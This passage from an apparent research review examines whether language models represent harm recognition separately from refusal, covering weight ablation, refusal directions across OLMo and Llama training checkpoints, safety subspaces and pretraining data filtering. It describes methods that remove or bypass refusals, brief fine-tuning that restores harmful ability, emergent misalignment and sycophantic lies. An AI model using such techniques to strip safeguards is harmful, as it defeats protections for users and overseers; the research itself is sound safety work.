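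The models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing the weights also damaged behavior close to the target. Llama's refusals of harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14B Qwen model still answered nearly all of these questions but opened with an apology 73% of the time.

Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, and removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less. A third control is less convincing. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest on answers to trivia questions, and factual accuracy and harmful answers declined together. They conclude that factual knowledge can't be separated in this way, so the separation of harmful answers isn't just a product of the method. But answers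 score higher for harmfulness when they contain specific information, which a model can't provide after losing its factual knowledge. A fairer comparison would be to remove the ability to write another particular kind of text, such as legal advice or verse.

The weights for different kinds of harm overlapped. Removing those found with malware requests, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both categories. The model may have common machinery for harmful content, or the overlap may arise because all these answers require the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

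Emergent misalignment did not follow this pattern. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributed this to the compression of harmful abilities into few weights. The revised version dropped "unified" from the title and reports that removing the harmful-answer weights before fine-tuning only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Removing weights chosen using the bad advice itself worked much better, and removing those chosen using bad advice on one subject usually helped with the other subjects.

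These experiments show that the weights are necessary for much of the harmful output. They are not sufficient, since a model that keeps only these weights stops working. Removing them also doesn't erase the underlying knowledge. After brief further training on harmful examples, the edited models regained much of the lost ability, though some of their answers copied the format of harmful instructions without any usable content. The classifier often missed that difference. It scored an edited model's poem condemning the Holocaust higher (0.47) than the original model's poem praising it (0.36).

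### Four capabilities and what each removal did

Orgad and colleagues applied the method to four capabilities to test whether writing harmful content depends on the same weights as understanding it. They measured refusal by searching replies for stock phrases. They measured explanation by asking the model to analyse why a request was harmful and having a judge model grade the reply from 1 to 5. They measured detection by asking the model yes-or-no questions about whether a request was harmful, using both harmful requests and harmless counterparts.

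| Weights removed | Harmful answers (0–1) | Harmful requests refused | Explanation (1–5) | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| None | 0.55 | 85% | 4.6 | 99% | 2% |
| For harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% | 4.2 | 100% | 32% |
| For refusing | 0.73 | 6% | 3.0 | 99% | 39% |
| For explaining harm | 0.03 | 23% | 1.2 | 17% | 12% |
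| **Qwen2.5 14B** | | | | | |
| None | 0.17 | 100% | 5.0 | 99% | 0% |
| For harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% | 3.9 | 90% | 8% |
| For refusing | 0.78 | 4% | 3.7 | 63% | 0% |
| For explaining harm | 0.51 | 98% | 3.7 | 99% | 0% |
| For detecting harm | 0.07 | 81% | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

(The harmful-answer scores are with refusals bypassed, except where the model refused less than a quarter of requests anyway. Llama has no row for detection because its detection accuracy, trivia accuracy and coherence all collapsed together.)

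Harmful answers and refusals show a pattern that neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Some patients with brain damage can recognise an object but can't reach for it accurately, while others can reach for it but can't recognise it. Because both kinds of patient exist, the two abilities must depend at least partly on different parts of the brain. If only one kind existed, the surviving ability might simply be easier and so withstand more damage. In Llama, removing one set of weights cut the harmful-answer score from 0.55 to 0.04 without reducing refusals, and removing another set cut refusals from 85% to 6% without reducing harmful answers.

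This dissociation is weaker than the medical one, because refusing and complying are alternatives. A patient can lose recognition without getting any better at reaching, but a model that refuses less will usually comply more. A single dial from refusal to compliance would give the same pattern, since turning it one way would remove harmful answers and turning it the other way would remove refusals. This is a serious possibility because the refusal weights in the table are those with the most *positive* scores on harmful answers, so the two removals take weights from opposite ends of one ranking.

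The test with refusals removed and bypassed is the best evidence against this objection. The edited Llama could hardly refuse in that test, yet its harmful-answer score was still about half that of the unedited model. Something besides its readiness to refuse must have changed, but the table's figure of 0.04 overstates how much.

### Whether recognition survives

Qwen could still recognize most harmful requests after Orgad and colleagues removed its harmful-answer weights, but it usually refused to say whether a request was harmful. It refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions and 99% of the requests for an explanation, compared with 0% and 1% before the edit. The edited Llama refused every request for an explanation. When the researchers supplied a neutral opening for the yes-or-no answer, Qwen called 90% of the harmful requests harmful and none of them harmless. The other 10% of its replies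 gave no clear answer. Scoring only the replies given without this opening would have wrongly suggested that the edit had destroyed recognition.

The results from Orgad and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that producing harmful content is separate from understanding it. Removing weights raised the share of harmless requests that Llama called harmful from 2% to 32%. In Qwen, removing the harmful-answer weights lowered the explanation grade to 3.9, nearly as far as removing the explanation weights did (3.7). The grades may also be too high, because the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of an expected explanation, which could contain part of the answer.

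The rows for refusal help show whether a harmfulness measure still works once a model stops refusing. Detection got worse in both models. Llama called far more harmless requests harmful, while Qwen missed over a third of the harmful ones, and in each model the other kind of error stayed at 1% or less. The models may have kept their information about harm and only shifted their threshold for saying "yes". The probability that each model assigned to "yes" would show whether it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. This interpretation fits Llorente-Saguer's result that the AUROC of probes, which doesn't depend on such a threshold, barely fell in refusal-ablated models.

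Orgad and colleagues also removed refusal with a rougher method, from Wei and colleagues (2024), which takes out about 2,600 times as many weights and did more damage. Qwen then labelled 18% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones as harmful. That gives a $d'$ of about 0.26, which is close to no discrimination, so a shift in threshold can't explain the result. The model still wrote mostly coherent text and answered 64% of trivia questions correctly, down from 69%, but its explanations were faulty. For example, it objected to a request to pirate software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Whether stated recognition survives the removal of refusal therefore depends on the method, and a result from one refusal-ablated model may not hold for another.

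The oddest result is in the last row of the table. With its detection weights removed, Qwen answered "no" 99% of the time when asked whether harmful requests were harmful, but still refused 81% of such requests. Read literally, this would mean that refusal barely depends on recognising harm.

It seems more likely that the edit removed the model's tendency to answer "yes" and left its recognition of harm largely in place. The original model answered "yes" to nearly every harmful request, so the weights that score highest for detection are largely those that make it say "yes". Removing them would make the model say "no" to everything, and it did. Once the researchers got past its refusals to explain, its explanations of harm were still good, at 4.5 out of 5. Its average on a set of general tests that includes yes-or-no questions fell from 66% to 51%, a much larger drop than on trivia. Using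 the neutral labels suggested for the reply-inversion task would test this explanation.

The overlap between the sets of weights seems to support separate capabilities more than the outputs do. For every pair of capabilities, the weights in both sets made up less than 3.3% of the weights in either. But little overlap doesn't guarantee that the capabilities are independent. The refusal and explanation sets were almost disjoint, yet removing the refusal weights lowered Llama's explanation grade from 4.6 to 3.0.

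### Where refusal sits

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that stay intact. If so, removing the weights in a few neighbouring layers should stop the model from refusing. They searched for the smallest run of layers in which removing the weights had about the same effect as removing the whole set. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, such as layers 11 to 15 of the 32 in Llama (counting from zero). For harmful answers, it took half the layers in Llama, and half was not enough in either Qwen model.

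The contrast fits the idea of a gate, but the two searches weren't equally demanding because the refusal search used the rougher edit. If that edit removes weights evenly across layers, it removes about 400 times as many from five layers of Llama as the entire harmful-answer set contains. A fair comparison would remove the same number of weights in both searches.

### Pretrained and aligned models

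Orgad and colleagues repeated the removal in models at different stages of training to find out whether safety training creates the separation between harmful answers and other abilities. They varied how many weights they removed and recorded the largest reduction in harmful answers for which trivia accuracy fell by no more than a given number of percentage points. The figures here use a limit of 10 points.

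With refusals bypassed, the reduction was 57% in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 95% in the aligned version, which had instruction and safety training. Qwen shows no such difference. The reductions were 97% in the pretrained 14B model and 96% in the aligned one, and 95% and 94% in the corresponding 32B models. Orgad and colleagues point out that the pretrained Qwen models already refused or added warnings in 40% to 48% of cases, and suggest that these models had seen alignment data. That is plausible and matches other evidence that base models refuse, but it means that Qwen can't be used to compare models with and without safety training.

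The family of OLMo-3 7B models offers a closer look, because its developers released checkpoints from each stage.

| OLMo-3 7B checkpoint | Reduction with refusals bypassed | Reduction with refusals also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47% | not tested |
| After mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| After training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| After preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
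| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the edit seems to work mainly by making the model refuse more, since most of the reduction in harmful answers disappears once refusals are removed. From preference optimisation onward, the edit reduces harmful answers even in a model that can't refuse. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first installs a gate and later concentrates harmful answers in fewer weights.

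Mistral 7B Instruct, by contrast, was trained to follow instructions without explicit safety training. With refusals bypassed, its reduction was 90%, not far below Llama's. With refusals removed, its reduction fell to 40%, while the aligned Llama and Qwen models reached 92% to 97%. Instruction training alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the deeper separation.

It is less clear that preference optimisation itself is the cause. Each OLMo checkpoint has had more training of every kind than the one before, and Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of alignment from that of further training. The jump from 55% to 78% during training on long texts, before the main safety stages, also needs explaining. Model size matters too. Among aligned Qwen2.5 models, harmful answers were inseparable from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, and separable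 at 7 billion only with a considerable loss of those abilities.

An older experiment suggests how preference optimisation could have such an effect without rewriting the model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it to make GPT-2 medium, a small model that predates chat assistants, less toxic. The average toxicity of its replies to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the cosine similarity between the old and new weights stayed above 0.99, and the weights that promoted toxic words were still there. Many small changes to other weights had shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic weights less often. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity back by reactivating those weights. This agrees with the recovery of Orgad's edited models after further training, since in both cases the knowledge remained in the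 model after the behaviour was suppressed.

The OLMo results are only indirect evidence on whether harmfulness directions measure safety training, because they concern how a model produces harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tested detection and explanation only in finished chat models, so their results don't show how recognition changes between training stages. Studies of directions at successive checkpoints address that question more directly.

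### Whether a separate safety subspace exists

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They took five base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, subtracted each model's weights from those of its aligned version, and extracted the main directions of the change. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should act through them more than harmless fine-tuning does.

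Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions. The models learned both mathematics and harmful behaviour better than when random directions were kept. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave 53% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 50% for random directions. The harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80, compared with about 1.65. When they removed the main directions from an update that mixed both kinds of data, mathematical performance and harmfulness declined together. They conclude that any training is effective along these directions and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

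Llama 2 7B fits this conclusion less well. With half the directions kept, its harmfulness score rose from 1.74 to 2.61 along the main directions but only to about 2.1 along random ones. Its mathematics score reached 26% along the main directions and 25% along random ones. In that model, the advantage of the main directions of alignment over random ones was much larger for harmful learning than for mathematics.

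The two groups' findings are mostly compatible because the groups looked for different things. Ponkshe and colleagues tested broad directions that run through whole weight matrices, while Orgad and colleagues removed individual weights and spared those needed for ordinary tasks. If the removed weights changed about as much during alignment as the average weight, they would account for only around 0.001% of the squared length of the total change, far too little to shape its main directions. Sparing the weights needed for ordinary tasks matters too, since Wei and colleagues also damaged general abilities when they removed safety weights without doing so. Ponkshe and colleagues also used models of sizes where Orgad and colleagues found either little separation or separation that came with damage to general abilities.

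Together, the two sets of results show that a small set of weights can be critical for harmful answers, even though the model also uses most of what those answers require for everything else it writes. This rules out the simple view that safety training adds a self-contained module that someone could remove whole.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with mathematics prompts. They take this as evidence against distinct activation patterns for harm. The finding is compatible with probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, because two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still occupy different parts of it. For example, suppose all activations lie on one line, with harmless prompts between 1 and 2 and harmful prompts between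 4 and 6. The groups' subspaces overlap completely, but a score along that line separates the groups with an AUROC of 1.

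## Following harm and refusal through training

If a harmfulness direction measures safety training, a model should lack it before that training begins, and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts should grow as the training proceeds. Llorente-Saguer found that directions transfer from base models to instruction-tuned ones, which suggests that the separation exists earlier. But two checkpoints can't show when the separation appeared, and a direction that tracked a quirk of the prompts would transfer just as well. Researchers can use the OLMo checkpoints to follow a direction from the random starting weights to the finished chat model.

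### High scores from an untrained network

In their LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace did this for OLMo 3 7B. They used 39 checkpoints, 35 of them from pretraining. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference in means at layer 15 for seven categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and financial crime. Each category had 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca. They describe the result as an exploratory report, and it is best to treat it as one.

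AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. This can happen because an untrained network still gives each token its own random vector. The random layers mix these vectors without erasing the differences between them, so the activations still roughly reflect which words the prompt contains. A new prompt then scores high on the difference-in-means direction if it shares words with the harmful training prompts.

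To test this, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary and left the directions unchanged. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed near 1 even at initialisation, so some other cue must have remained after the rewriting.

They then used Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts, which replace the harmful words but keep the sentence structure. The untrained network scored near chance on these prompts, and AUROC rose more or less steadily with training. When the harmless prompts also had new phrasing, early scores were high again because the harmful and harmless prompts once more differed in form.

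The usual score therefore can't show when harm recognition appears. The cleaned prompts give better evidence of the timing. Scores on them began rising long before the last three checkpoints, which are the only ones that come after any post-training. This counts against the view that harmfulness directions measure safety training.

A comparison with truthfulness supports the suspicion about the prompts. AUROC for a truthfulness direction, tested on statements about which country a city is in, rose during pretraining rather than starting near its maximum. True and false statements of this kind use much the same words, so an untrained network has few differences in wording to separate them by.

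Maruyama and Pace also repeated the procedure 20 times with random labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, about chance, but at late checkpoints single runs scored far above or below that, so someone who ran this control only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A random split leaves slightly more harmful prompts on one side. If harm is among the largest differences in the activations, that small imbalance is enough to align the direction with harm or against it.

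### The shift at supervised fine-tuning

Maruyama and Pace found that the directions changed most between the base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. This shift appeared in every category, and most of it persisted through preference optimisation and into the final model. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model the chat format and how to follow instructions, and they had no copy of the model fine-tuned without safety examples, so they couldn't isolate the effect of safety training. Tsatsos found that fine-tuning on another model's outputs rotated harm directions and directions for unrelated properties by comparable amounts, so a shift at this stage may have little to do with safety.

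The length of a difference in means is the gap between the harmful and harmless averages. In the earlier hypothetical checkpoint example, that gap doubled over two safety stages. In OLMo 3, it settled early in pretraining and changed only slightly at later stage transitions. The spread within each group settled too, so the gap relative to the spread probably did not grow much either. This is the most direct evidence against the prediction that the signal grows with safety training, but it comes from one layer of one model. Maruyama and Pace chose that layer because it gave the highest AUROC in the final checkpoint.

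They also tested whether a direction taken from one checkpoint worked on the others. Directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onward worked on later pretraining checkpoints and on all the post-training ones. Post-training directions also began to work on checkpoints from about that step. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have adjusted a direction that the model already had. However, this test used the original prompts with all their shortcuts, so the direction that carried over might represent a shortcut.

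The stages differed more clearly under steering. Before steering, the final chat model refused about 31% of an even mix of harmful and harmless questions. Adding directions from the start of training made its output incoherent. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly, while post-training directions raised it steeply even when added in small amounts. Subtracting directions lowered refusals only a little.

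Post-training may have added a refusal component to the direction, which would explain the extra strength. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have moved the signal that later layers respond to, so older directions no longer line up with it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because Maruyama and Pace measured refusals without asking the steered model whether the requests were harmful. They also didn't run a control with a random direction of the same length.

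### What a rotation changes

Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measures a similar shift in OLMo-3. It tracks the moral subspace, a set of three directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones, across 25 states of the model. The subspace's cosine with its fully pretrained version rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. It fell to 0.757, an angle of about 40°, after supervised fine-tuning, and stayed within 0.002 of that value through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

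A probe for moral content was 100% accurate in every state, so the turn did not destroy the information. (It was also 100% accurate at step 1,000, which suggests a test as easy as the one that an untrained network passed.) To see why accuracy can survive a turn, suppose that training multiplies every activation $x$ by a rotation $R$. A direction $w$ fitted afresh after training becomes $Rw$, and the scores are

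$$(Rw)^\top (Rx) = w^\top R^\top R\,x = w^\top x$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity for any rotation. Every prompt keeps its score. The old direction applied to the new activations gives $w^\top R x$ instead, which can be quite different. In the invented model from the opening section, a quarter turn has this effect:

| Request | Before | After | Score, old direction | Score, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
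| How to make a bomb | (5, 3) | (−3, 5) | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| How to steal someone's identity | (3, 5) | (−5, 3) | −0.6 | 5.8 |
| How to make a cake | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| How to write a cover letter | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The old direction now has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half, and the new one has an AUROC of 1. A researcher who reused the old direction would wrongly conclude that training had removed harm recognition.

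Rotating the whole space also leaves the angle between any two directions in the same model unchanged, so if that angle changes, training has done more than rotate the space. Maruyama and Pace saw such a change at supervised fine-tuning, when the directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the one for general harm.

Ying and colleagues found a larger change of this kind for truth. They trained probes on other kinds of true and false statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The probes detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in two base Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Each probe was trained and tested on the same model, so a rotation alone would not have changed its score.

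Reblitz-Richardson calls the 40° turn "a single rigid rotation". The evidence is that probe accuracy and the number of effective dimensions stayed constant. This is consistent with a rotation, but would also be true if fine-tuning had changed the moral directions and left most others alone.

### The refusal direction in base and aligned models

Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the aligned OLMo-3 with a precursor computed from the same contrast in the base model. The two are weakly related. Their cosine is 0.155, an angle of about 81°, while 95% of random directions with matched covariance have a cosine below 0.070. Noise can't explain the low value, because directions computed from random halves of the prompts agreed with a reliability of 0.99.

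This 0.155 comes from comparing a model before and after alignment, and the matching figure for moral content is 0.757. That difference is large, and it supports the claim that post-training builds most of the refusal direction and mostly preserves the moral ones. The paper exaggerates the difference by comparing 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, which was measured between two states within pretraining.

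The cosine similarity between the precursor and the final refusal direction also stayed flat, between 0.139 and 0.155, over 13 checkpoints. Those checkpoints all come from the training on long texts at the end of pretraining, so they give little evidence about earlier training, though Reblitz-Richardson infers from them that the precursor never drifts towards the final direction.

A similar contrast appears in other models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that truthfulness directions were nearly the same before and after post-training and worked equally well in either model. Refusal directions from before and after post-training had very low cosine similarity. To test the effect on behaviour, they ablated refusal directions on harmful prompts and added them on harmless ones. The results below are for the base Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it with only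 supervised fine-tuning on the public Tulu 3 collection, and Meta's own chat version.

| Prompts refused | Base | Supervised fine-tuning only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction ablated | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction ablated | – | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
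| Harmless, base direction added | – | 85% | 8% |

The base direction has almost no effect in the chat version. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base models to post-trained ones in general, but the result for the supervised fine-tuned model (middle column) is less clear. Adding the base direction made that model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so at least part of the mechanism that turns the direction into refusals remained after supervised fine-tuning.

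The contrast with truthfulness may also be partly due to differences in method. For truthfulness, the researchers gave every model four worked examples first, which showed the base model what the task was. For refusal, they gave it no examples. They also selected each refusal direction by how well it controlled refusal, which is hard to judge in a model that refuses only a fifth of harmful prompts.

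Transfer works better from chat models to base models. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues took refusal directions from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B and applied them to the base models. Adding a direction made the base models refuse more, and ablating it nearly eliminated their refusals. In these models, chat training seems to strengthen something already present in the base model.

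LLaMA 1 7B differed in that ablation did not stop the base model from refusing, and ablating the base model's direction in the chat version did not stop that version from refusing either. The base model also refused differently, with short, blunt replies. Steering it often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or isn't able to fulfill it.

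### How refusal training could create a direction

The OLMo 2 1B base model rarely refuses. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found a working refusal direction by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and refusal directions from later training stages were closely aligned with it.

Suppose that a training example pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal whose first token is $r$. The loss on that token is $-\log p(r)$, where $p$ holds the model's predicted probabilities. Its gradient with respect to the last-layer activation $h$ just before the reply is

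$$\nabla_h\left(-\log p(r)\right) = -w_r + Wp$$

Here $w_r$ is the vector that the output layer uses for token $r$, and $Wp$ is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by each token's predicted probability. Training reduces the loss by moving the activation against the gradient, roughly towards $w_r$. If most refusals in the data start with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for nearly every harmful prompt in the same direction. Answers to harmless prompts open in many different ways, so training doesn't push their activations in a common direction.

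This account is idealised, because training changes weights and only indirectly changes activations. The actual changes Labunets measured from single training steps only partly matched the refusal direction and its surrounding subspace. More varied openings made refusals harder to remove by ablating one direction, as expected from this account.

Labunets computes the direction as the usual difference in means at the post-instruction token, so a harmfulness direction read there can contain a component that safety training added. Reading the direction at the instruction token instead reduces this risk, because the model does not predict its reply from that position.

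### Eighteen pairs of models

Weng and colleagues compared harm recognition and refusal before and after post-training in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For recognition, they trained probes on what each attention and MLP module adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they converted the residual stream into predictions of the next word and computed

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \frac{\text{total probability of refusing words}}{\text{total probability of complying words}}$$

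If the refusing words' total probability is 0.30 and the complying words' is 0.10, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A module's "refusal writing" is the score after its update minus the score before it. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average refusal writing for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

The AUROC of the harm probes did not rise systematically after post-training. The difference in refusal writing, summed over the MLP layers, rose in all 18 pairs. It rose in only 12 pairs for attention. Post-training also made the writing more specific to refusal and moved it towards the end of the network:

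| Measure | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing of refusing words, relative to control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention writing of refusing words, relative to control words | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Negative MLP writing, relative to positive | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

This is good evidence that post-training changes refusal far more than it changes what a harm probe can read. However, Weng and colleagues read the chat models just before the answer, with the prompt in a chat template, and the base models at the last token of the bare prompt. When they used the same input and position for both models in six pairs, MLP writing still increased in all six.

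The flat probe scores are harder to interpret, because a probe that separates prompts by wording will score about the same before and after post-training, whether or not the model has become better at recognising harm. The OLMo 3 results show that such a probe can score high even in a network that recognises nothing. Repeating the comparison on closely matched requests would better test whether post-training leaves recognition unchanged.

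### Base models that have already seen refusals

All these comparisons assume that the base model has had no safety training, which is often untrue. In the second stage of its pretraining, OLMo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text. *Olmo 3* reports that these included 1.1 billion tokens of Tulu 3 fine-tuning data, 5 billion from Flan (another instruction collection), and reasoning traces from other models. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the Tulu 3 data, and it then refused 99% of harmful prompts. Unless the developers removed the refusals from these data, the OLMo 3 base model had already been trained on many of them.

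This affects the two OLMo 3 studies differently. Maruyama and Pace found directions from step 80,000, in the first stage, before the model had seen any of these data, so the directions can't come from Tulu 3. Reblitz-Richardson found a weak precursor of refusal in checkpoints after the second stage, and it may come from the instruction data. Such data could also explain why Orgad and colleagues saw weights become more separable before supervised fine-tuning.

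Other developers say less about their data. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data include "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and that Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe text.

Such data can't explain every refusal, as the LLaMA 1 results already showed. A reply in the same discussion reports a test of Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, an openly documented dataset. It refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare "User" and "Assistant" format. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, often by claiming not to understand. A base model continues the text it is given, and in writing about assistants, they sometimes decline requests. One commenter thought that a model asked to play a "henchman" would be less scrupulous. A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the character that the prompt suggests,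 so a single figure such as 13% or 48% is a poor control for refusal tendency.

Some developers now deliberately include safety training in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes filtering harmful text and rewriting some of it with explanations of why it is harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, these reflections cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant of the method cut it to 1.0%. Base models trained in these ways have already had safety training, so researchers testing whether a harmfulness direction measures safety training need to know what was in the pretraining data.

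### Changing what a model knows about harm

Researchers can also filter pretraining data to vary how much harmful text a model is trained on, then check whether harm recognition changes without any safety training.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share ranged from 0 to 25%. Without any safety training, the models became steadily better at identifying toxic text as that share rose. Probes on the attention heads were also more accurate, but only by about 1 percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). Among the 50 words closest to the best toxicity probe, about 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan data and 6 in the model trained without it.

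Despite their better recognition, the base models produced more toxic text. When 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, the toxicity score of their output rose from 41 to 50 on a scale of 100. But their toxicity was easier to reduce by steering. Weak steering lowered the score to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained on clean text, and worsened general language prediction by almost the same amount in both.

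These experiments separate knowledge of toxicity from safety training more cleanly than a comparison of base and chat models can, but they have two weaknesses. The models trained on 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. The experiments also measure toxicity, which is a property of how a text is written, and a harmful request can be polite.

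In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text stripped of medical content, which served as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest models scored near chance on medical exams, but a linear probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model. After training to refuse health questions, the model with the strictest filtering refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not refuse other requests notably more often.

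Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model separates familiar text from unfamiliar text. Probes on the filtered models did worse when they had to distinguish between two topics within medicine, neurology and infectious disease. Similarly, a model that has read little about weapons might separate weapons requests from cookery requests because the words are unfamiliar, and a probe's high accuracy would then be mistaken for excellent harm recognition. The same model would have much more difficulty distinguishing the "twenty pound" notes from the "stage money" in Wu and Wei's matched requests.

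*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering training data can durably keep precise knowledge about biological threats out of a model, but does not durably prevent toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. The paper suggests that these tendencies don't require precise knowledge. A model can therefore be willing to help with a weapon without knowing how, and neither its willingness nor its lack of knowledge shows whether it recognises the request as harmful.

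A stronger experiment would vary both the pretraining data and the safety training. Researchers could pretrain one model with text about a harmful subject and another without it, then give copies of each either safety training or instruction training of the same length with no safety examples. A direction that measures harm recognition should be worse at separating harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones in the models pretrained without that text, whichever fine-tuning they received. A direction that measures safety training should differ between the two kinds of fine-tuning.

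## The published results arranged as a Campbell-Fiske matrix

Researchers have measured harm recognition and refusal in many ways, but mostly in separate studies with different prompts and models. Arranging their results as a Campbell-Fiske matrix shows which comparisons exist and which are missing.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, came closest to making the comparisons on one set of prompts. They studied 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they took 100 harmful prompts that it refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. They used the average activations of the two groups to score new prompts, as Latent Guard does, separately at the instruction token and the post-instruction token. The test prompts were 410 harmful and 638 harmless requests from other collections.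 Every model refused at least 198 harmful requests and 23 harmless ones, and answered at least 70 harmful ones, so all four combinations of harm and refusal occurred in each.

Two other papers report reliability figures. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that harm directions computed from random splits of the data have a cosine similarity above 0.97. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether each of 1,200 replies was a refusal. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

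### Results across prompts

Each row of the table pairs two methods. The "Recognition" and "Refusal" columns each compare two measurements of the same trait, and the last column compares a measurement of one trait with a measurement of the other. Directions from the instruction token and the post-instruction token count as separate measures.

| Methods compared | Recognition | Refusal | Recognition with refusal |
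|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with replies | Empty | Chang and colleagues: kappa of 0.65 between two people; four models | Meguimtsop and Acuna: correlation of about 0.07 between calling a request misconduct and refusing it; eight models |
| Activations with activations | *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*: cosine above 0.97 between random splits. Llorente-Saguer: 73° between two ways of reading tokens; four models | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*: split-half reliability of 0.99; OLMo-3 7B | Zhao and colleagues: cosine of about 0.1 between harmfulness (instruction token) and refusal (post-instruction token); Llama 2 |
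| Replies with activations | Empty | Mishra and colleagues: AUROC of 0.95 for refusals, post-instruction token; 15 models | Mishra and colleagues: AUROC of 0.81 for refusals, instruction token; 15 models |
| Intervention with replies | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*: harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B, none in Llama 3.1 8B under a stricter control | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*: removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to 0%; OLMo-3 7B | Orgad and colleagues: removing refusal weights cut the harmful requests called harmful from 99% to 63% in Qwen2.5 14B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B |
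| Intervention with activations | Empty | Wollschläger and colleagues: ablating one refusal direction weakened another; Gemma 2 2B | Llorente-Saguer: harm AUROC within 0.014 after removal of refusal; four families |

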